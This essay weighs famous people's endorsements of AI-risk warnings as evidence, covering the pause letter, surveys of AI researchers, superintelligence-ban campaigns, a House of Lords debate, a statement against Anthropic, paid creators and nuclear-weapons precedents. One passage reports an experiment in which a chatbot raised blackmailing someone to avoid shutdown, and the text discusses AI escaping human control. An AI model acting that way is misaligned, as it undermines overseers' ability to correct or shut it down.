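Better-known advocates now made the older complaint about distraction. The institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) in the pause letter's first footnote as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Three of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected. Mitchell told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Tegmark answered that citing people meant only that they supported that particular sentence. That is normal academic practice, but a reader who saw 12 pieces of research cited in a call for a pause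 could easily have assumed that their authors wanted one.

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Nobody had yet tested whether talk of existential risk reduces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

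Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18, though it should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

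One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The researchers ran the third study partly to check such results, and it found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which chance could easily explain.

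This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where distraction was always more plausible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, not after years of them.

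### What other AI researchers thought

Hinton and Bengio were also only two of many thousands of researchers, and reporters had sought them out because they were eminent and alarmed. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 other AI experts played down the idea of evil robot overlords and called for professional standards, a code of conduct and strong regulation. As in 2015, we can't tell from the names on either side what most researchers think.

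The largest survey on the question went out that October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 invited. They were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

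In answer to a separate question, 68% of these researchers said good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

Grace had run a similar survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether the events of 2023 changed researchers' minds. Respondents to the later survey expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, instead of 2060. But the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so nearly all of the increase came before Hinton left Google.

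The surveys had different respondents, and the 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, though respondents from the other four held similar views. The figures still suggest that the warnings did little to change researchers' views. The warnings may have mattered more by making it respectable to say publicly what many researchers had already said anonymously.

Most researchers did not want what the pause letter demanded, either. When asked which rate of global AI progress would make them most optimistic, 39% chose a faster rate than the current one and 35% chose a slower one, including only 5% who chose "much slower". More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

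### Can the survey be trusted?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine better than people at every task. This is true of the question about good and bad outcomes, but the extinction questions didn't require that assumption and their median answers were still 5% or 10%. The assumption therefore cannot explain why the figures are so high.

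Other complaints are harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Respondents also seem not to have worked out their numbers carefully. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by any route, and another the chance that it would do so because people could not control it. The second chance cannot be higher, since the first includes it, yet 51% of the second group put it at 10% or more, compared with 47% of the first group. The gap is small enough to be random variation, but it should have gone the other way. Wording mattered far more in the questions about timing. Respondents asked when machines could do every job gave a date about 70 years later than those asked when machines could do every task.

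Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the survey, suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates and that seniority made little difference to the extinction estimates, which partly answers her concern. They could not check whether people who found the subject silly chose not to reply.

People who seek out the subject think very differently from the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% before the speakers began. The AI researchers' answers give no sign that their sample was as self-selected as this audience.

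### Surveys since 2025

In a later survey, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting any particular danger. The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

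Karanam's title answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes too far, for much the same reason as Etzioni's reading of his poll in 2016. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The survey is better evidence that researchers seldom think of extinction first, which might surprise someone who knew the field only through its most famous members.

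Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gathered more considered judgments from 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used a three-round Delphi process, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's, and then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most eminent member of the group. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10%.

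These figures are not comparable with the 5% for extinction, because Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. A few severe cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that the experts may have had different ones in mind. The study is therefore evidence that AI experts expect serious harm soon, but it provides little evidence of how many share Hinton's fear of extinction.

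Support among AI researchers for the pause letter's demand seems to have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but that question was about AI in general, so part of the difference may come from the wording.

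## What do politicians, clergy, economists and celebrities add or cost?

By 2025 the organisers of the 2023 warnings had the support of leading AI researchers and were looking for allies in politics, religion and entertainment. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump. Neither the prince nor Bannon has special knowledge of whether such a system would escape control, so their signatures are better evidence of whether the demand has political support.

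A signature can be evidence that a ban has political support without being evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose a reader thinks Bannon would sign with probability of about 7% whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 1, so his signature doesn't change the reader's estimate of the danger. Suppose the reader also thinks there is a 20% chance that a ban has a large following on the American right, and that Bannon would sign with probability 20% if it does and 4% if it doesn't. That ratio is 5, so by Bayes' rule his signature raises the probability of a large following from 20% to about 56%.

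### A ban with supporters on the left and the right

Signatories of the one-sentence October statement called for a ban on superintelligence development until most scientists agree that it will proceed "safely and controllably" and it has strong public support, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, so a person could sign out of worry about jobs alone.

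More than 700 people had signed the call to ban AI superintelligence at its launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, and the total later passed 50,000. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time. Gizmodo also names the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former UN human rights chief Mary Robinson, and Friar Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. As in 2015 and 2023, celebrities got the headlines. Prince Harry comes before Hinton in the title of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) ran under a headline about banning superintelligence "before it destroys the world", though the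 statement's preamble lists extinction last.

Only scientists can judge whether the first condition for lifting the ban has been met. The second condition is public acceptance, on which a duke or a broadcaster has as much right to speak as anyone else. But even 50,000 signatures don't measure public opinion, because people who oppose a ban had nothing to sign.

The demand soon reached legislatures. British peers were repeating it by January 2026, and Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, has since announced the first American bill to ban superintelligent AI. Campaigners were already lobbying for such laws, so it is hard to say how much the famous supporters contributed.

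In March 2026 more than 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. The declaration's priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told the newspaper that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

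A teachers' union knows what AI is doing to classrooms, and an actors' union knows what its members fear from studios, but this knowledge doesn't help predict whether a superintelligence would resist correction. The Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. The organisers can reply that people only need to agree on a law and can have different reasons for supporting it. The technology critic Merchant (2026), for example, flatly rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, but thinks the idea may help a movement he supports against big technology companies.

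A coalition like this may split when legislators start drafting specific laws, because a law requiring that actors be paid for the use of their voices would satisfy the union without doing anything about superintelligence.

Support from across the political spectrum can also be less independent than it looks. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article from the political right, alleges that effective altruists founded Humans First, a group that claims to give ordinary Americans a voice on AI, and left their names off its website. It also alleges that they recruited Joe Allen, a close associate of Bannon, as a co-founder to make the group credible to conservatives. If that is right, a reader who counts Humans First and the Future of Life Institute as separate signs of public demand is counting some of the same people twice. But Allen had already written a book attacking transhumanism,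 the project of using technology to transcend human limits, so his opposition was probably sincere. Most political coalitions recruit allies this way, so the alleged hiding of the founders is the stronger complaint.

### Clergy, laureates and economists

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). In October he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) adds that he thought many of the ethical principles were already known but the world lacked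 institutions to put them into practice.

These are moral judgments, and a pope has standing to make them. They provide no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, and a person could accept all of them and still think superintelligence is impossible.

In July more than 200 public figures met for three days at the papal summer residence in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, for a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) opens with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the discussions at the assembly were more sober. Karen Hallberg, a physicist who leads Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, said "I am not afraid; I am concerned" and warned against letting algorithms interpret satellite images or military situations for the people who command nuclear weapons.

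Hallberg's research is on condensed matter, but Pugwash works on nuclear policy and there were nuclear experts at the meeting. An expert can also assess the danger of an error in an early-warning system without any theory of superintelligence. The Nobel Peace Prize winners Maria Ressa, a journalist, and Muhammad Yunus, known for his work on lending to the poor, had less expertise on that point. Most participants wanted governments to set up safeguards before abuses became impossible to control. Dumont reports agreement on that general aim but no binding commitment by any government.

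The economists who issued a statement on 13 July had the expertise best suited to their subject. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution, and in far less time, and they asked for research, policies and institutions to address risks such as mass job losses. More than 200 people signed, including 15 Nobel laureates on the day of publication, according to The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026). The laureates included the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Michael Spence.

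An economist's prize is relevant to how workers and firms respond to a new technology, but much less relevant to how fast the technology will improve, which the warning also depends on. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, said AI "may give us only a few years" to adapt. He had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March, and the signatories included OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. These people may know more than the laureates about the next generation of systems, but their employers benefit when investors expect a transformation. The statement is strong evidence that leading economists think governments should prepare, and weaker evidence that the change will come within a few years. It did not address extinction, so it is not evidence about that risk.

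### How British parliamentarians used the names

In a short House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, several peers cited prominent people who had warned about AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Fairfax, who had secured the debate, said that Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and company chiefs had called the risk of extinction a global priority. Lord Goldsmith quoted the same 2023 statement, then the pause letter signed by Musk and Steve Wozniak. He said these people could not be dismissed as Luddites because they were "the architects of this brave new world". Baroness Ritchie cited the chief executives who had signed, and Baroness Foster cited Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner.

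Hinton's Nobel Prize made the warning sound more authoritative but added no evidence, since he signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and won the physics prize in 2024. The peers also relied on overlapping sources. Three cited the statement, and two of those three, Fairfax and Ritchie, thanked ControlAI for help with a speech or for briefings. Ritchie's claim that no technical solution was in sight came from those briefings. By Goldman's test, listeners should treat much of this as a single source.

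ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to back a statement that opens by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs. Staffers and MPs warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by ControlAI's count more than 100 had signed by February 2026. The campaigners wanted politicians to commit publicly so that others would feel able to follow, much as the Center for AI Safety had hoped to do with researchers in 2023. They found that how a meeting went depended more on a politician's background and interests than on their party.

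The signatures of 100 parliamentarians are good evidence that AI risk is no longer a politically embarrassing subject in Westminster, though 100 is still a small minority of the two houses. They add almost no evidence about AI itself, since the signatories mostly learned of the danger from the group that asked them to sign.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object that acclaimed scientists give the idea of uncontrollable AI legitimacy and media attention even though its plausibility remains contested. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. They also note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. ControlAI argues that politicians have very small staffs and no time to search for technical papers, so someone has to bring them the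 experts' views. They can both be right, because a legislator has to defer to somebody but would be better informed by also hearing how widely the experts disagree.

The Lords heard some disagreement. Baroness Bennett said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and that many experts doubted language models would ever reach it. She was more worried about power cuts and severed undersea cables.

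Fairfax asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. The minister, Lord Leong, agreed to none of these. He said the recent warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was not about panic or science fiction. He pointed to the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and to up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. He also said most AI should be regulated where people use it.

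Baroness Harding said the AI Security Institute studies what models do, not what they should do, and suggested that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists could help to settle what they should do. A moral philosopher in this role would not need an opinion on the probability of extinction. There is a precedent in the inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology that the philosopher Mary Warnock led between 1982 and 1984. Laboratories could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days at the time, but her committee proposed a 14-day limit on research, and that rule has lasted for 40 years.

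### Turning the same kind of coalition on Anthropic

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* with prominent signatories. The signatories accuse Anthropic, a company known for safety work, of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its safety reputation to court investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

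The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, two well-known novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Safety researchers also signed, and *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, did too. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the 2023 survey of AI researchers because he objected to its questions, signed, as did the president of MIRI.

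Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The wording helped them agree because the opening sentence attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. A signatory who thinks the danger is imaginary can therefore still accuse the company of hypocrisy. The coalition's breadth shows wide agreement about Anthropic's conduct, but it is little evidence of whether AI will escape control.

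A Fields Medal doesn't help anyone judge that conduct either. Hart's work on contracts may be relevant to whether a company's promises can bind it, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe can assess its lobbying. Readers can check some of the charges without deferring to anyone. For example, they can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy to test the Center's claim that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February. Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

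The charge about lobbying is more open to dispute. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) called the decision to circulate it a very bad sign in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic ultimately wants in law. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the company has also said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

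Frank reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. The share sale went ahead, and the stock closed its first day up 17%, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors may have rejected the accusation, or accepted it and bought anyway, since a reckless company can be profitable.

The statement may have done more for the reputation of AI safety researchers. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse these researchers of promoting regulation that favours Anthropic, which took early investment from two of the AI safety movement's largest donors. But the statement attacked Anthropic the day before its shares began trading, which people working on the company's behalf would be unlikely to do.

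### What happened when Musk changed

Organisers can't control what a famous supporter does next. Elon Musk paid for the first large round of AI safety grants in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI the same year. By 2023, when he signed the pause letter, he was setting up xAI to compete with OpenAI, so readers who had trusted his warnings as those of a worried donor had reason to ask whether he was trying to slow down a competitor. He later became one of Trump's most prominent allies, which gave Democrats a new reason not to listen to him.

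Bareis and colleagues call the alliance between Musk and Trump perhaps the most striking example of existential-risk thinking meeting political power. But The National (2026) reported that Trump has tried to remove guardrails for American technology companies and weaken state laws on AI. If Musk used his access to argue for the regulation he had favoured in 2014, he doesn't seem to have persuaded Trump.

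In early 2025, 54% of US adults had an unfavourable view of Elon Musk, according to the Pew Research Center. That does not show that he made people less worried about AI, since someone can dislike him and still agree with him. Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's warnings about AI irresponsible, was even less popular, with two-thirds viewing him unfavourably.

Musk's involvement did more concrete harm to one safety advocate, because it gave OpenAI grounds to demand his private correspondence. During the company's legal battle with Musk, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode. OpenAI's lawyers demanded all documents about his communications with Musk, including any on AI safety legislation that Encode supported. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, according to *The Influence Machine*.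 A lawyer suing OpenAI in another case saw the subpoenas as intimidation, while OpenAI described them as "a routine step in litigation".

Musk's stated view of superintelligence may have changed too. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for it. In a 2026 post quoted in Torres's *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres, a critic of both Musk and the AI safety movement, thinks Musk now accepts the replacement of humanity, though he once ended his friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page over that idea. One short post is thin evidence for that, and Torres also reports that Musk fired an xAI employee who had argued that people should accept extinction by a worthy successor. But anyone who adopted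 the 2014 warning because Musk gave it, rather than because of Bostrom's arguments, would now have to decide which of his statements to believe.

### Paid messengers

Campaigners also pay people with large online audiences to discuss AI. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow*, which drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of their posts during it were about AI's effects on society.

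Payment makes a creator more likely to repeat a claim whether or not it is true, so their endorsement is weaker evidence for it. A sponsored video can still contain good arguments, which viewers can judge for themselves. Green took ControlAI's money for his programme, which gave the group access to his audience, but he told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

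Competition for viewers may distort the message more than the money does. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent its shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

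David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory rhetoric for a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which endorsed the March declaration, but she thinks the money flowing into both camps has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

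The organisers answer that the public doesn't know what experts fear and gets much of its information from creators. *ControlAI's Creator Outreach* adds that AI companies spend far more. OpenAI paid "low hundreds of millions" for a podcast, and the industry is putting hundreds of millions of dollars into political campaign groups. By comparison, ControlAI asks donors for about $50 million a year to seek an international ban, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. Some critics have also accused ControlAI's leaders of being deceptive about existential risk. Miotti replies that they have discussed it openly for years, including in his 2023 article for *Time*.

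Supporters of the industry pay creators too. Tech Oversight (2026), which endorsed the March declaration, reproduces a *WIRED* report on Build American AI, an industry-backed group that paid lifestyle influencers to promote American AI. Two of them labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. Viewers who know that ControlAI sponsored a video can discount it accordingly, but these influencers' followers were not told who had paid for the posts.

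## What happened when scientists spoke outside their fields about nuclear weapons?

Eminent scientists signed warnings about nuclear weapons decades before anyone signed one about AI, and enough time has passed to check several of their claims.

### Szilard's argument and Einstein's signature

Ernest Rutherford was the leading nuclear physicist of his day when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. He had in mind experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that they used far more energy than they released, because nearly all the protons missed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so reach the nucleus more easily. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, the number of neutrons could double at each step, and about 80 doublings would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium. But in 1933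 nobody knew of an element that behaved this way. Rutherford's forecast depended on whether physicists would find one, and his expertise covered only what they had already found.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in late 1938 that uranium atoms split. By the following summer, Szilard had reason to think a uranium bomb was possible and Germany might build one. He doubted he had the political connections to get noticed, according to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, so he went to Albert Einstein, whom he had worked with in Germany. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Einstein signed it. The economist Alexander Sachs, who knew Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October 1939, after the outbreak of war delayed him.

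Einstein was a physicist, but he had not worked on chain reactions and had not considered the possibility until Leo Szilard explained it to him. His letter to Roosevelt, which the Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter* reproduces, opens by citing recent work by Enrico Fermi and Szilard that Einstein had seen in manuscript. Roosevelt didn't have to rely on Einstein's word, because his advisers could question the two people who had done the experiments.

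The National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* is generous in crediting the letter with launching what became the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and the full industrial effort began two years later. In between, physicists in Britain calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Einstein's name got Szilard a hearing and a small grant, but the large sums came only after specialists had produced better estimates.

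The main claim in Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt held up, but he and Szilard thought an atomic bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and Germany never came close to building one. The letter was private, so it drew no public backlash. Einstein later called it the greatest mistake of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

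### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

In April 1955, days before he died, Einstein signed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's public appeal against nuclear war, which Russell presented in London that July. Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes, although Russell's was for literature. At least three had directly relevant knowledge. Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, had analysed the fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test. Frédéric Joliot-Curie had helped show that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and the geneticist Hermann Muller had discovered that X-rays cause mutations.

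The signatories wrote that "the best authorities are unanimous" that a war with hydrogen bombs might possibly end the human race. They did not name these authorities or give a probability, so readers could not check the claim of unanimity. They expected most victims to die slowly from radioactive fallout. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, states that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Famine and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions. If nuclear war does threaten humanity's survival, the main danger is probably famine and social breakdown, which the signatories did not mention.

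Critics noted that Joliot-Curie was a Communist, and in 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the meetings that grew out of the manifesto as useful to Soviet propaganda. The first of those meetings brought 22 scientists to the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Participants met in private and did not represent their governments, which let American and Soviet specialists discuss technical problems. In 1962 some of them proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea, but he and Kennedy could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

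Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to show that any treaty would have failed without them, but they turned an appeal by famous people into regular work by people who knew the subject. Pugwash still does this work, and in June 2026 it helped convene natural scientists, political scientists, lawyers and policymakers in Stockholm. Its *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduces the resulting papers.

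### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling also signed the manifesto. In 1957 he started a petition to end nuclear tests, and the following January he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. As a chemist he had shown that sickle-cell anaemia comes from an abnormal molecule, so he knew something about inherited disease, but he was not a specialist in radiation or genetics.

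Pauling based his estimates of the harm from fallout on an assumption that many geneticists shared, that every dose of radiation does some damage in proportion to its size. If fallout gave each person a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, it would kill about 2,900 of the 2.9 billion people then alive. Pauling emphasised totals like this, and he also counted future generations, because tests produce carbon-14, which remains radioactive for thousands of years.

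The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, emphasised the risk of fallout to each person, which he compared to that of being an ounce overweight. He and the chemist Linus Pauling could have agreed on every number and still disagreed about nuclear testing. But in a televised debate with Pauling in 1958, Teller also said that such small doses might be harmless or even beneficial. He was as far outside his field on that question as Pauling was, and more specialists agreed with Pauling. In 1956 a panel of geneticists at the National Academy of Sciences had found no safe dose for inherited damage. The next year Edward Lewis, a geneticist at Pauling's own university, published evidence that leukaemia might also have no safe threshold. The geneticist Hermann Muller signed Pauling's petition, and his signature is stronger evidence than those of hundreds of scientists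 from unrelated fields.

Pauling faced hostility for his campaign. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused because he feared for their careers, and the senators did not charge him with contempt. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, *Life* magazine called the award a "weird insult from Norway".

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed that summer to test nuclear weapons only underground. Pauling helped make fallout a public issue, but so did researchers in St. Louis who measured radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis gave both superpowers a strong reason to negotiate. Most radiation regulators still assume that even small doses raise the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. The prediction about inherited defects has less support. Researchers who followed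 the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors found no clear increase, though they could have missed an effect as small as the one Pauling expected from fallout.

Pauling argued against nuclear tests using evidence that specialists had already published. He was later just as confident about vitamin C, but specialists' evidence on it contradicted his claims.

### Who discovered nuclear winter?

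In 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, warming the air there and leaving the ground colder than usual. The astronomer Carl Sagan worked with his former students James Pollack and Brian Toon, and with Thomas Ackerman and Richard Turco, to apply this finding to volcanic eruptions on Earth and then to nuclear war. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce huge quantities of smoke.

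Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) published their results in the journal *Science* as *Nuclear winter*. They first chose a war, then estimated how much dust and smoke it would produce, how much sunlight this would block and how far temperatures would fall. Their climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. It calculated how sunlight and heat moved up and down the column, but it had no winds or oceans. The dimming depends on a quantity called optical depth, written τ:

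share of direct sunlight reaching the ground = e^(−τ), with the sun overhead

In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), light fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures reached −15 to −25°C. Even 100 megatons detonated over large cities could keep the optical depth above 2 for weeks, which means less than about 14% of direct sunlight would get through, although scattered light would add to this. The researchers called their results "necessarily imprecise".

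None of the five was a weapons designer. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes them as students of planetary atmospheres, so they were specialists in how smoke and dust affect sunlight. Turco had also studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years. Sagan understood the research well but was not a major contributor to it. The estimates also depended on how modern cities burn and how high their smoke rises, which none of them mainly studied. No single field could answer the question of nuclear winter, as is also true of the risk from advanced AI.

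### What Sagan's fame did

Sagan had presented the television series *Cosmos* and was probably the best-known scientist in America. On 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the *Science* paper appeared, he described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that more than 10 million Americans received with their Sunday newspapers. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) gave a temperature of −25°C for the group's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, and Sagan wrote that human extinction seemed a real possibility. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have missed something that would make the effects milder, but thought it more likely that they had missed further harm.

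Sagan wrote that more than 100 scientists had already scrutinised the results, and *Science* had accepted the paper. So he didn't bypass expert review, but journalists and other scientists had his summary two months before they had the calculations. In an essay for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) also proposed cutting nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size, and cited papers that were still in press.

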